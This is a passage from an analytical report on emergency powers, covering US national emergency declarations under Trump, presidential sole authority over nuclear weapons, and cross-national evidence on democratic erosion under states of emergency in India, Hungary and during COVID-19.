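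A president can renew a national emergency without supplying evidence or winning a vote. The 2024 notice extending the September 2001 emergency, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Declarations of Future National Emergencies*, gives the reason as "Because the terrorist threat continues". By the Brennan Center's reckoning, one of the Iran emergencies technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the outgoing administration had renewed it early the year before and the next notice came late.

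The number of powers is a better measure of what a president could do than the number of emergencies. In *The 911 presidency*, the Associated Press, citing Brennan Center research, reports 150 statutory powers that require a declared emergency, including powers to suspend environmental rules and take over the transport system. The Senate committee's 1973 count of 470 is not directly comparable, because it also included powers that needed no declaration or applied only in wartime.

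### The increase in 2025 and 2026

Presidents declared about seven national emergencies per four-year term between January 1981 and January 2025, according to The New York Times' *How Trump Used 10 Emergency Declarations to Justify Hundreds of Actions*. The Brennan Center counts eleven declarations by Trump in the first seventeen months of his second term, more than four times that pace. Eight of them came in the first eleven weeks, including three on a single day to justify tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China over illegal drugs. He declared three in the nearly fifteen months that followed, much closer to the usual rate.

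The purpose of Trump's emergency declarations changed more than their pace. On his first day back in office he declared emergencies at the southern border and over energy, and officials have linked the energy emergency to the electricity that AI needs. In April 2025 he declared one over the trade deficit and used it to tax imports from nearly every country under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which no earlier president had used to impose tariffs.

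According to the Associated Press' *The 911 presidency*, 30 of Trump's 150 second-term executive orders had used some kind of emergency authority by June 2025. In under five months, he had invoked the International Emergency Economic Powers Act 21 times, as often as Obama did in his whole first term. George W. Bush invoked it 14 times in his first term.

Trump signed 96 executive orders between mid-June 2025 and the spring of 2026, judging by the order numbers, and 23 of them declared, changed or relied on a national emergency, according to the Brennan Center's list. That is about 24 percent, compared with 20 percent in the earlier count, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because the list leaves out emergency powers that do not depend on the NEA. Most of the 23 orders adjusted tariffs, sometimes lowering them, and one lifted sanctions on Syria. Emergency authority had become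 a routine way to run trade policy, even though new declarations had slowed.

The administration says its declarations respond to real emergencies. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, told the Associated Press that Trump was using emergency powers to fix "catastrophes" he had inherited, including open borders, inflation and the dangers of trade deficits. Vice President JD Vance argued that foreign governments were threatening to cut off critical supplies such as ingredients for medicines, which he called an emergency by definition. John Yoo, who helped expand presidential power as a lawyer in the Bush administration, thinks that presidents use these powers to fill a political gap when Congress chooses not to act, and that Trump has taken the practice further.

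Vance's argument is reasonable for a country that depends on a hostile supplier for a vital good, but it does little to justify tariffs on dozens of friendly countries. Don Bacon, a Republican congressman, objected that setting tariffs for 80 countries is "policy, not emergency action". Trade deficits have also lasted for decades, so they are hard to call unusual. Yoo's explanation is probably accurate as a description, but as a justification it would excuse a president who acts because Congress considered and rejected his proposal, as it did with the border wall.

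Rosenzweig, a former official in Bush's Department of Homeland Security, makes the broader case against Trump's declarations in *State of Permanent Fake Emergency*. He believes the system mostly worked while presidents showed restraint and Congress and the courts were willing to check them, but that these limits are now failing. Some of his examples don't appear in counts of emergencies declared under the National Emergencies Act. In August 2025, for instance, Trump cited a crime emergency to take temporary control of Washington, D.C.'s police under a separate law on the city's government, although violent crime there had fallen by about a quarter in the preceding six months.

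Rosenzweig overrates the earlier system, which let emergencies run for decades while Congress neglected its reviews under presidents of both parties. He is more convincing when he argues that presidents' self-restraint did much to limit abuse. Elizabeth Goitein, who studies emergency powers at the Brennan Center, told the Associated Press that it was remarkable "how little abuse there was before". Even before 2025, the law would have allowed much of what presidents chose not to do.

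Legislators from both parties have proposed that an emergency end after 30 days unless Congress votes to keep it. This would remedy the imbalance Johnson found in constitutions, which make emergencies easier to begin than to end. A bill to make this change failed to advance in 2023, and a president who wanted to keep his powers could veto such a law too.

In February 2026, after the Supreme Court ruled that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs, Trump ended the tariffs he had imposed under it. He left the emergency over the trade deficit in place, and a month later he renewed it for another year.

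## Institutional history: nuclear weapons and permanent presidential power

An American president must at least publish a notice every year to keep a national emergency in force, but the president's power to use nuclear weapons requires no declaration, notice or renewal. That power began in a declared war and has outlasted it by about eighty years. In the earlier cases, the executive gained new powers because of an attack or a political crisis. In this case, the new power came from a technology, the atomic bomb, and it has lasted because the technology still exists.

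### From wartime secret to government monopoly

The Army's Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs, and supporters of a government-led AI programme now borrow its name. It cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, most of whom did not know what they were making. Officials hid the spending inside the Army's budget. The publisher's description of the historian Garry Wills's *Bomb Power*, reproduced on BookBrowse, claims that Congress never discovered the project. This is slightly overstated, because the War Department told a few congressional leaders in 1944 so that they could get the money approved. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who was investigating waste in war spending, asked about a huge plant in Washington State. The secretary of war told him it was secret, and Truman dropped the matter. He learned the details only after he became president in April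 1945.

Congress wrote much of the wartime secrecy around nuclear weapons into permanent law instead of letting it end with the war. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which Truman signed that August, replaced the Army's management with an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians. The Commission owned all fissionable material in the country (the uranium or plutonium in a bomb) and every plant that could make enough of it for a weapon. It owned even the material that private laboratories lawfully produced, though it had to pay compensation. The Act also cancelled patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons.

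The rules on information were just as sweeping. An early version of the bill had a section called "Dissemination of Information", which favoured releasing nuclear information "with the utmost liberality". While Congress was considering the bill, the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that was after atomic secrets. The final law replaced the section with one called "Control of Information", according to Wikipedia's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

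The new section created a category called restricted data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power. Normally an official must decide that a document is secret, but restricted data is "born secret", meaning it is secret from the moment it exists unless the government decides that publication would be safe. Anyone who disclosed it in order to harm the United States could face execution if a jury recommended it.

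Read literally, the born-secret rule covers even an idea that a physicist works out without seeing a government file. The government relied on the rule in 1979 to stop a small magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, which a journalist had pieced together from public sources and interviews. A judge blocked the article for about six months. The government dropped the case when a newspaper printed similar information, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates the right to free speech.

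Congress gave the Act no end date, but the Act's ban on sharing information about industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries was to last only until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Congress had made no such declaration by 1954, when it rewrote the law. The ban applied even to Britain and Canada, which had helped to build the bomb, and it caused a serious rift with Britain, according to the encyclopedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. *Public Law 235* (1951) loosened the ban slightly by letting the president approve some exchanges if Congress's atomic energy committee was informed.

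### Loyalty checks and the Oppenheimer hearing

The 1946 Act also controlled who could see restricted data. The FBI had to investigate a person's "character, associations, and loyalty", and the Commission then decided whether giving that person access would endanger national security. Since nobody could work on nuclear weapons without access, the executive could end a weapons scientist's career without accusing him of a crime.

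J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs and later chaired the Commission's main scientific advisory committee. In 1949 the committee advised against a crash programme to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, but Truman went ahead with it. In 1953 a former congressional aide, William Borden, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent, and the Commission suspended his clearance.

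At the hearing in the spring of 1954, Oppenheimer had fewer protections than a defendant in court. The FBI had listened to his conversations with his lawyers and passed reports to the Commission. His lawyers could not see some of the secret documents that the Commission's lawyer used to question him. The hearing board found him loyal but recommended, two to one, against restoring his clearance, partly because of his conduct over the hydrogen bomb. The Commission agreed, four to one.

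The security concern was real, because Oppenheimer admitted lying to security officers in 1943 about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union. But the government had known this for years while it relied on his advice. The board also treated his view of a weapon as a reason to doubt him, which warned other scientists that they could lose their access for giving unwelcome advice. In 2022 the energy secretary cancelled the decision, citing the unfair process.

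### How a president orders a launch

The president's sole authority over nuclear weapons began as a limit on the military. The day after the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945, Truman's government told the Army not to drop another atomic bomb without his express approval. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, describes sole authority as Truman's way of restraining his generals. Long-range missiles later left a president only minutes to respond to an attack, and the government built its procedures around that deadline. The Congressional Research Service describes how an order would pass down after a warning:

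1. The president joins an emergency conference with the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other commanders, who describe the attack and the possible responses.
2. The president chooses from a book of prepared war plans, reportedly kept in a case that a military aide always carries nearby. If there is time, he can ask for a new plan.
3. He proves his identity to officers at the Pentagon with codes from a card he carries.
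4. He sends the order to the Pentagon and to Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces and has the weapons launched.

The president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement. Advisers may object, but neither the military nor Congress can overrule the president. Officers are required to obey only legal orders, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about an order's legality to lead to discussion and perhaps a changed order, rather than a refusal. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off missile duty and later discharged him.

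A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. Such a short deadline is a good reason not to wait for Congress during a nuclear attack, but a weak one for letting a president start a nuclear war alone, since Congress could debate a first strike for days beforehand. American law does not distinguish between the two cases, and the Congressional Research Service finds no legal barrier to a first strike other than the laws of war.

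Fear of a sudden attack also led President Dwight Eisenhower to delegate some of this power. In the late 1950s he secretly authorized some commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him. The public saw the documents only decades later.

### Did the bomb change the constitution?

In *Bomb Power* (2010), Garry Wills argues that the bomb changed the American constitution in practice without a formal amendment. He sees the Manhattan Project as the model. Presidents learned from it that they could run a vast programme with secret money, screen its workers for loyalty and tell Congress almost nothing, and they applied the method to spy agencies, covert operations and undeclared wars. The country needed a permanent system to build, guard and deliver the weapons, which left it in what a hostile Publishers Weekly review of the book calls "permanent semi-emergency". Presidents'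 authority to launch the weapons also increased their power in unrelated matters. In 2008 Vice President Cheney defended the Bush administration's broad view of presidential power by pointing out that a president could launch a devastating nuclear attack and "doesn't have to check with anybody".

Congress supplied some of this authority itself in the 1946 Act, which let the president order weapons transferred to the military for whatever use "he deems necessary" for national defence. The London Review of Books' *Bomb Power*, an essay on Wills's book, treats this as a grant of unsupervised authority over the bomb. But the clause mainly concerns moving weapons from civilian to military custody and does not mention starting a war, so it is weak support for a power to launch a first strike.

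Elaine Scarry, a Harvard professor who writes on literature and law, goes further in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014). The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and she reads the right to bear arms as a way to spread military power across the population. In her view, a country therefore cannot properly go to war until its legislators and citizens have had a chance to refuse. Nuclear weapons let one person kill millions without their consent, which she considers monarchy. According to Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* (2014), she observes that Congress has not formally declared war since the bomb was invented. She concludes that the country should give up its nuclear arsenal, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bomb Control*.

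Wills's critics object mainly to how much he blames on one cause. Coffey, in *Bomb Power*, complains that Wills makes "One Thing" explain "Everything". In *Jeremy Bernstein on Garry Wills' 'Bomb Power'*, the physicist lists factual errors from the book's first 26 pages. Coffey's objection is more serious, because the long rivalry with the Soviet Union, which began just after the United States acquired the bomb, would probably have produced a large standing army and powerful spy agencies anyway. Presidents had also taken great power in earlier crises, as Lincoln did in the Civil War.

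Scarry's point about declarations of war has a similar weakness. Formal declarations have become rare since 1945 even among countries without nuclear weapons, and presidents sent troops to fight without one long before then. Her argument is strongest for a nuclear first strike, which could decide a war before Congress could meet. But abolishing the weapons may not be the only remedy. Perkovich (2010), in *Book Review*, thinks the end of the Cold War should make it possible to combine nuclear deterrence with more deliberation.

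### What Congress kept and what it gave back

The War Department wanted a bill that gave military officers a much larger role in running atomic energy. Many of the scientists who had built the bomb campaigned against it, and Congress chose a civilian commission. The president could remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and courts could review the commission's actions. Creating the commission was a victory for civilian control, but it mostly moved power within the executive branch.

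The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy is better evidence that power over nuclear weapons did not simply pass to the president. It had nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five of each from one party. Joint committees usually only study a subject, but this one handled all legislation on atomic energy and could demand documents and witnesses. The Atomic Energy Commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed". Most of the legislators who later renewed Section 215 without knowing about the telephone programme had no such guarantee.

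Yet the Committee often wanted more weapons than the president did, and its chairman pressed Truman to build the hydrogen bomb. In 1960 some members toured bases in Europe and were alarmed at how loosely allied forces guarded American weapons. Their complaints helped bring in coded locks that prevent unauthorized use. The locks tightened the president's control, so a strong legislature had helped strengthen sole authority. Congress abolished the Committee in 1977.

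The government gave up control most clearly in civilian nuclear power. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the U.S. Congress let private companies build and own reactors under licence, and ten years later it let them own the fuel. In 1974 it moved reactor licensing to a separate regulator. Congress also has 90 days to review agreements to share civilian nuclear technology with other countries, but it now needs enough votes to override a veto to block one. Two senators introduced a resolution against a deal with Saudi Arabia in October 2026, and it faces this requirement, according to Common Dreams' *Democratic Senators Aim to Block Trump Nuclear Deal With Saudi Arabia* (2026).

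Secrecy has eased too. In 1993 the energy secretary disclosed 204 previously secret nuclear tests, and in 2010 the government published the size of its arsenal, then 5,113 warheads. Such openness still depends on the executive, and the first Trump administration stopped publishing the number for a time.

Control of nuclear weapons did not make any president a dictator. Richard Nixon had sole authority over thousands of them in 1974, but this did not help him when the Supreme Court ordered him to hand over his tapes and his party deserted him. A president cannot use a nuclear weapon to silence a newspaper or win a vote. Launch authority has enormous effects but few uses, whereas a president can use powers over surveillance, detention or trade against people at home.

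### Proposals to limit sole authority

DiPippa recounts in *Nuclear Weapons, the War Powers, and the Constitution* that in November 2017, during a confrontation with North Korea, a congressional committee considered limits on the president's nuclear authority for the first time in over forty years. The committee took no action. Members of Congress have since introduced several bills, nearly all concerning a first strike.

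The strictest bill, the Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025, would forbid spending money on a first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized the strike. Sirota argues in *How To Stop Trump From Blowing Up The World* that it would also help commanders refuse an order that Congress had not authorized. The bill defines a first strike as one launched before two senior officials confirm that there "has been a nuclear strike" on the United States or its allies. This leaves unclear whether a president could respond to missiles still in the air.

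The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025 avoids that problem by exempting a launch on warning. The act would require the defence secretary to certify most other first strikes, according to congress.wiki's *The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025*. But the president appoints the defence secretary and can dismiss them, so this would be a much weaker check than a vote in Congress.

Congress's authority to impose such limits is uncertain. Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* (2020) reports that most legal experts think Congress has authority over how the military is organized and equipped, and the president has authority over tactical decisions. A spending ban relies on Congress's authority over equipment and organization, but a president could call the choice of weapon tactical. There is also a strategic objection, because allies without nuclear weapons rely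 on an American promise that may include using nuclear weapons first. Dumbacher notes that these allies want the promise to continue. She cites a poll in which 61 percent of Americans were uncomfortable with sole authority, but few legislators have backed the bills.

The war with Iran made the question urgent again in 2026. In April, President Trump warned that "a whole civilization will die tonight". In May, Slovic and McDermott (2026) argued in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* that Trump's psychology raised the risk of nuclear use. Trump said on 15 October that he would not use nuclear weapons against Iran. Later that month, more than 200 groups asked Congress to make clear that it did not authorize such use, according to Common Dreams' *200+ Global Groups Implore Congress to Prevent Trump Nuclear Attack on Iran*. Congress had already passed a resolution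 that year ordering Trump to end hostilities, but the resolution had not stopped the war.

### Why the power lasted

The American case can show that power may move to an elected executive and stay there for generations without a state of emergency, but one country's history with one technology cannot show how often this happens or how much of the change the Cold War alone would have caused. The British prime minister and the French president also make the final decision on nuclear use, so leaving it to one person does not depend on the American constitution. The comparison gives much less support to Wills's larger claim about the growth of the national security state.

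Three features of nuclear weapons help to explain why the concentration of power lasted:

- **Secrecy:** The law hid the facts that legislators, judges and voters needed to challenge the executive, and let the executive choose which experts could see them.
- **Speed:** A nuclear attack could arrive before any legislature could vote. The procedures designed for that case also gave the president power over slower decisions.
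- **State ownership:** The government owned the weapons and the material for making them, so no private company could refuse to cooperate or build its own.

Civilian nuclear power began under the same law in 1946, with the same secrecy and state ownership, but no one had to decide within minutes whether to start a reactor. Congress later let companies own reactors and published much of the science behind them, and the executive lost some of its control. This fits the idea that secrecy, state ownership and the need for fast decisions keep power concentrated, although the cause may also run the other way. Congress may have felt able to relax secrecy and state ownership because a power station seemed much less dangerous than a bomb.

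## Statistics across countries: what happens to democracies under states of emergency

Political scientists and economists have compared dozens of countries over several decades and found that democracies deteriorate more often during a state of emergency than outside one. It is much harder to tell whether the emergency causes the deterioration, because a leader who wants to weaken a democracy also has a motive to declare an emergency.

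### How much more often democracies erode

*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2021), the source of the best-known estimate, found that democracies were 75 percent more likely to erode under a declared state of emergency than without one. It covered 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and defined erosion as a substantial decline in a country's democracy score from the Varieties of Democracy Institute (V-Dem) in Gothenburg, Sweden. V-Dem bases these scores on the judgements of more than 3,000 experts.

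*When Democracy has a Fever*, a working paper by Lührmann and Rooney (2019), first put the figure at 59 percent. The revised paper (Lührmann and Rooney 2020) raised it to 75 percent, and the published article kept that number. The abstracts of all three versions describe the same number of democracies and the same years, and they give no reason for the change. It presumably comes from a different coding of the data or a different statistical model. The direction of the result stayed the same, but its size seems to depend on choices that other researchers might make differently.

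These percentages are relative increases, which are easy to misread. Suppose a democracy without an emergency has a 2 percent chance of eroding in a given year. That figure is invented, but it is close to the rate implied by 54 erosions among about 60 democracies over 43 years. A 75 percent higher risk would be 3.5 percent. Of 1,000 such democracies, 20 would erode in a year without an emergency. In a year with one, 35 would erode and 965 would not. With the older figure of 59 percent, about 32 would erode in the emergency year. If the emergency lasted ten years, the chance of erosion would accumulate to about 30 percent, compared with 18 percent without one.

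The count of 54 comes from *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), a Good Authority article in which Lührmann and Rooney explained their first results to a general audience. They also reported that 86 percent of the declines that coincided with an emergency ended in the collapse of democracy. That is close to the rate for all democracies that start to erode. Of 96 such episodes between 1900 and 2019, with or without an emergency, 19 stopped short of breakdown and the rest, about 80 percent, ended in collapse.

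All these numbers depend on expert judgement. *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, an article that looks for more objective indicators such as how competitive elections are, warns that changes in experts' bias could look like changes in the countries they score. An expert who reads that a government has declared an emergency may lower the country's score for that reason alone, which would create part of the association that Lührmann and Rooney found.

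### India, 1975 to 1977

India's 1975 emergency is a clear example of a leader having motives to seek emergency powers before the declaration. On 12 June 1975, a court in Allahabad found that Prime Minister Indira Gandhi had broken election law in her 1971 campaign and barred her from elected office for six years. She appealed, while opposition parties planned protests to force her out. Late on 25 June, the president signed an emergency proclamation at her request, citing "internal disturbance", and the cabinet approved it the next morning. India was already under an emergency declared during the 1971 war with Pakistan.

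Police arrested opposition leaders that night, and the government censored the newspapers. Over the next 21 months the authorities arrested more than 100,000 people under emergency laws, and in one year a government campaign sterilized more than 8 million people, many of them under pressure or by force. Parliament, with many of its opposition members in jail, amended the constitution to stop courts from reviewing the emergency or the prime minister's election. It also postponed the national election due in early 1976. In April 1976 the Supreme Court ruled, by four votes to one, that detainees could not challenge their detention in court while the emergency lasted.

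In January 1977 Gandhi called an election. Historians still argue about her reasons, and she may have expected to win. In March voters voted her party out of power, she lost her own seat, and the emergency ended. The next parliament undid many of the changes and in 1978 rewrote the emergency clause.

A data set would correctly record India as a democracy that eroded under an emergency. But Gandhi already wanted to escape the court's ruling, and the emergency gave her the means, since she could hardly have jailed the opposition and censored the press in ordinary times. Lührmann and Rooney's first title fits this case because it compares a state of emergency to a fever, which is a symptom of an illness and may also make it worse. A count of erosions would also treat India, which recovered within two years, the same as a country that never recovered.

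Counts of declarations can also miss democratic erosion. India has declared no national emergency since 1977, but *Autocratization and States of Emergency* (Dagan and Benvenisty, 2026) examines its decline under Prime Minister Narendra Modi, along with declines in Hungary, Türkiye, Venezuela and South Korea. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Summary* of the study, Modi's government has used emergency powers in individual states, especially those run by the opposition, and has issued so many presidential orders that together they amount to undeclared rule by decree. Dagan and Benvenisty chose the five countries because each had been a democracy for at least 15 years and had declined, so the study can show how leaders use emergencies to weaken a democracy but not how often they do.

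### Separating the emergency from the leader

Leaders like Indira Gandhi could account for Lührmann and Rooney's whole result even if emergencies did no harm. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 years of democratic government, 1,000 are under leaders who want to escape democratic limits. These leaders govern under a state of emergency half the time, and other leaders do so a fifth of the time. Democracy erodes in 10 percent of the years under leaders who want to escape limits and in 1 percent of the years under everyone else, whether or not there is an emergency.

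| | Years under an emergency | Erosions | Years without one | Erosions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders who want to escape limits | 500 | 50 | 500 | 50 |
| Other leaders | 1,800 | 18 | 7,200 | 72 |
| All leaders | 2,300 | 68 (3.0%) | 7,700 | 122 (1.6%) |

Democracies could erode more often under states of emergency even if emergencies had no effect, because leaders who already intend to weaken democracy may be more likely to declare them. Lührmann and Rooney controlled for economic development, inequality and other features of a country that might explain both emergencies and erosion, but those features are weak evidence of what a particular leader intends. They conclude that emergencies bypass democratic processes in ways that "might promote" decline, and the evidence supports no stronger claim.

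A better test needs emergencies that leaders did not bring about, and natural disasters come closest. In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, a conference paper on consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018, Peltz compared emergencies by their trigger. Democracy tended to decline where governments had declared an emergency over a domestic, man-made event, but not where they had declared one over a natural disaster. If emergency powers themselves damaged democracy, they should do some damage after a flood too. The contrast suggests that the damage comes from political crises or from leaders who exploit them. It doesn't rule out some harm from the powers, because a government dealing with a flood may need fewer of them and for less time. Peltz also found abuse less likely in countries with an independent high court and an opposition able to investigate the government.

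Bjørnskov and Voigt asked whether the wording of a constitution affects what happens in a disaster. They used their Index of Emergency Powers, which *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* describes. The index averages six items, each scored from 0 to 1, and a higher score means more freedom for the executive. Three items measure how easily a government can declare an emergency, and the other three measure what it gains by doing so.

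India's constitution is a convenient example because the 1978 amendment changed several of the items. The scores below are illustrative, not Bjørnskov and Voigt's own, and use only 0, 0.5 and 1.

| Item | June 1975 | Score | After the 1978 amendment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who declares | President, on the prime minister's advice | 1 | President, on the cabinet's written advice | 0.5 |
| Who must approve | Both chambers within two months, by simple majority | 0.5 | Both chambers within one month, by two thirds of those voting | 0 |
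| Grounds | War, external aggression, "internal disturbance" | 1 | War, external aggression, armed rebellion | 0.5 |
| Dissolving parliament | No special power | 0 | No special power | 0 |
| Suspending rights | President may stop courts enforcing any basic right | 1 | The same, except for life, liberty and protections in criminal trials | 0.5 |
| Property and the press | President may stop courts protecting either | 1 | Press still exposed, and property no longer a basic right | 1 |
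| Average | | 0.75 | | 0.42 |

The fall from 0.75 to 0.42 reflects a real tightening of the rules, but the zero for dissolving parliament is misleading. Gandhi had no wish to dissolve a parliament her party controlled. She found it more useful to prolong its term, a power the index does not count.

*Emergencies: on the misuse of government powers* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2021) covers disasters in 122 countries, both democracies and dictatorships, from 1990 to 2011. It includes only years in which a disaster affected at least one person in a thousand, which leaves up to 1,511 observations. Bjørnskov and Voigt compared death tolls, controlling for the number of people affected, the country's income, population and form of government, and the previous year's deaths.

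More people died in disasters where the constitution gave the executive more emergency powers, which is the opposite of what we would expect if those powers helped with rescue work. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of the difference. How easily a government could declare an emergency had no consistent effect on deaths. In the more serious disasters, governments with more emergency powers also did more damage to the most basic protections, such as those against torture and political killing. Bjørnskov and Voigt conclude that many governments use disasters for purposes of their own, such as censoring critics.

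The economists found the same pattern whether or not the government had declared an emergency, which makes this conclusion less secure. If the powers caused the deaths, they should do so mainly when a declaration has activated them. Generous emergency clauses may instead be common in countries with poor public administration or a habit of unaccountable rule, where more people would die in an earthquake anyway. The economists ruled out another explanation, that disaster-prone countries had written more permissive constitutions, but not this one. Earlier findings are also mixed. Bjørnskov and Voigt cite a 1996 study by Davenport, who found less political repression in countries with emergency clauses, and a 2004 study by Keith and Poe, who found more abuses where those clauses constrained the executive more tightly.

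Terrorism is harder to study than earthquakes because a government's own conduct can provoke it. Bjørnskov and Voigt's *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?* (2020) covers 79 countries with Western-style constitutions. More attacks made a declaration more likely, and a declaration generally led to substantially more repression. In *Terrorism and emergency constitutions in the Muslim world* (2021), they write that governments frequently abuse emergency provisions to increase repression. Countries already under a state of emergency also suffered more subsequent attacks. However, governments that declare an emergency after a bombing probably face worse terrorist campaigns than those that do not, which alone could explain both the repression and the later attacks.

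The same study found fewer emergency declarations in election years. Bjørnskov and Voigt suppose that governments expect emergencies to be unpopular, though Bukele's re-election during El Salvador's emergency is a clear exception. The danger from terrorists does not follow the electoral calendar, so if governments declare fewer emergencies in election years, political calculation must affect at least some of their decisions.

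### Unlawful emergencies and the return to normal

A government can abuse an emergency while obeying the constitution, as Gandhi largely did. Both chambers of India's Parliament approved her emergency within a month. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, collected 853 declarations and judged that the government had broken the constitution in 115 of them, about 13 percent. These governments had declared an emergency improperly, ignored the constitution's rules while it lasted, or kept it going too long.

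Autocratic governments broke the rules more often than democratic ones, and governments did so more often in political turmoil than after natural disasters. More surprisingly, emergencies were more likely to be unlawful where the constitution required a second chamber to approve them. This is weak evidence against second chambers, because stricter rules produce more violations even when governments behave the same way. A president who never consults the senate, for example, breaks the constitution only if it requires the senate's approval. The low overall rate of violations therefore depends as much on how much the constitutions permit as on how well governments behave.

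Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), in *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?*, followed 850 emergencies and recorded how long each country took to regain its earlier civil liberties and quality of institutions. A fair share recovered very quickly, others took a very long time, and some may never recover. The quick recoveries are evidence against a ratchet effect in every crisis, though the slow ones are consistent with it. Many of the emergencies took place in dictatorships, and a dictatorship that had few liberties beforehand has little to restore, so the overall record may make recovery look easier than it is for a democracy.

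Bjørnskov and Voigt found slower recovery where constitutions give the executive more power. This finding has the same weakness as the disaster study, because those countries may have had the weakest courts and legislatures to begin with.

### The pandemic

COVID-19 was a better test than most crises of what governments do with emergency powers, because it reached nearly every country within a few months and no leader had created it. V-Dem tracked violations of democratic standards such as emergency measures without a time limit, discrimination, restrictions on the media, excessive limits on the legislature and violent enforcement. It did not count ordinary lockdowns.

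*An Update on Pandemic Backsliding* (Edgell, Grahn and colleagues, 2020) reported on 146 countries in June 2020. About two thirds of the democracies had committed no violations or only minor ones. Media restrictions were the most common problem. Emergency measures had no end date in 22 countries, split equally between democracies and autocracies.

A year later, democracies' record looked a little worse. *Pandemic Backsliding* (Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2021) used each country's worst score over fifteen months. By that measure, 34 democracies had minor violations or none, while 35 had moderate or major violations in at least one quarter. The United States and Belgium were just inside the moderate range. But the count for all 144 countries shows that most governments improved over time.

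| Violations | April to June 2020 | April to June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 34 |
| Minor | 31 | 49 |
| Moderate | 59 | 42 |
| Major | 37 | 19 |

Violations are hard to defend as a way to save lives. V-Dem's researchers found no relationship in 2020 between a government's violations and the number of COVID-19 deaths it reported, though governments that censor the press may also undercount deaths.

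The emergencies lasted longer than the worst abuses. International IDEA's *Pandemic states of emergency* (2022) counted as many as 93 in March 2020 and an average of 51 in force after 1 July that year, because many governments kept renewing theirs and some began new ones. Fewer countries used emergency powers against later waves of infection, even though those waves were much larger. Most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act expired in March 2022, and France ended its special health regime that August. The measures most likely to last were ordinary laws against false information, which governments in Hungary, Serbia, Türkiye and elsewhere passed during the pandemic and could later use against critics.

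International IDEA also found that weak democracies and partly authoritarian governments were the most likely to declare an emergency, while the strongest democracies and the harshest dictatorships were the least likely. Dictators could restrict people's rights without one, and strong democracies could often manage with ordinary laws and cooperation between parties. So even though no government had chosen the crisis, the countries that declared emergencies were already the ones whose democracies were most likely to erode.

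### Hungary

Hungary belonged to that group. On 30 March 2020 its parliament passed a law with no end date that gave Prime Minister Viktor Orbán what *How democracy could become one of the pandemic's lasting victims* (Calcea, 2021) calls "near-limitless power to rule by decree". Orbán's government used its decrees against political opponents as well as the virus. In April it took a large Samsung factory's local tax revenue from the opposition-run town of Göd and gave it to the county, which Orbán's party controlled.

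But Hungary had stopped being a democracy before the pandemic. V-Dem already classed it in 2019 as an electoral autocracy, meaning that its multiparty elections were not free and fair enough to count as democratic. Since 2010 Orbán's party had used its two-thirds majority to rewrite the constitution, bring the courts under its influence and put much of the media under its allies' control. It had widened the emergency clauses early on. In 2015 it used an ordinary law to create a separate state of emergency over migration, which the government kept renewing long after arrivals had fallen.

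Hungary's parliament ended the first pandemic emergency in June 2020, but Edgell and colleagues noted that a new law also let the government declare future emergencies without parliament's approval. A second pandemic emergency began that November, and in February 2022 the government used it to restrict a teachers' strike. In May 2022, shortly before that emergency expired, parliament amended the constitution to allow an emergency over a war in a neighbouring country, and the government declared one over Ukraine the same day. Hungary was not fighting in the war, and the decrees again covered matters that had little to do with the crisis. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, by 2026 Hungary had been under successive and sometimes overlapping emergencies since 2015.

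The order of events matters most for Lührmann and Rooney's question. Orbán had weakened the courts and the press years before he first ruled by decree, so the emergencies cannot explain how the decline began. His government could already pass any law it liked with two thirds of the seats, but decrees let it do so faster and with less debate, which probably helped to prolong the decline.

Hungarian voters removed Orbán in April 2026, when Péter Magyar's Tisza party won more than two thirds of the seats in parliament. The new majority was large enough to repeal the emergency clauses that Orbán's majority had written, but it also had a reason to hesitate. Lührmann and Rooney warned in 2019 that leaders who defeat a would-be autocrat have less incentive to restore the old limits while they are still securing their own control. A government that wants to dismantle its predecessor's system quickly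 may also find it convenient to rule by decree.

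## Surveys and experiments: how threat changes public support for civil liberties

Securitization succeeds only if its audience accepts a claim about survival, and in a democracy that audience includes the public. Pollsters can ask people which limits on liberty they would accept, and experimenters can show a randomly chosen group material about a danger and compare their answers with other people's. Both methods suggest that people who feel more threatened accept tighter limits on liberty. The effect is usually moderate, and it depends on which liberty is limited, whose liberty it is, and how much people trust the government.

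### Threat and trust after September 2001

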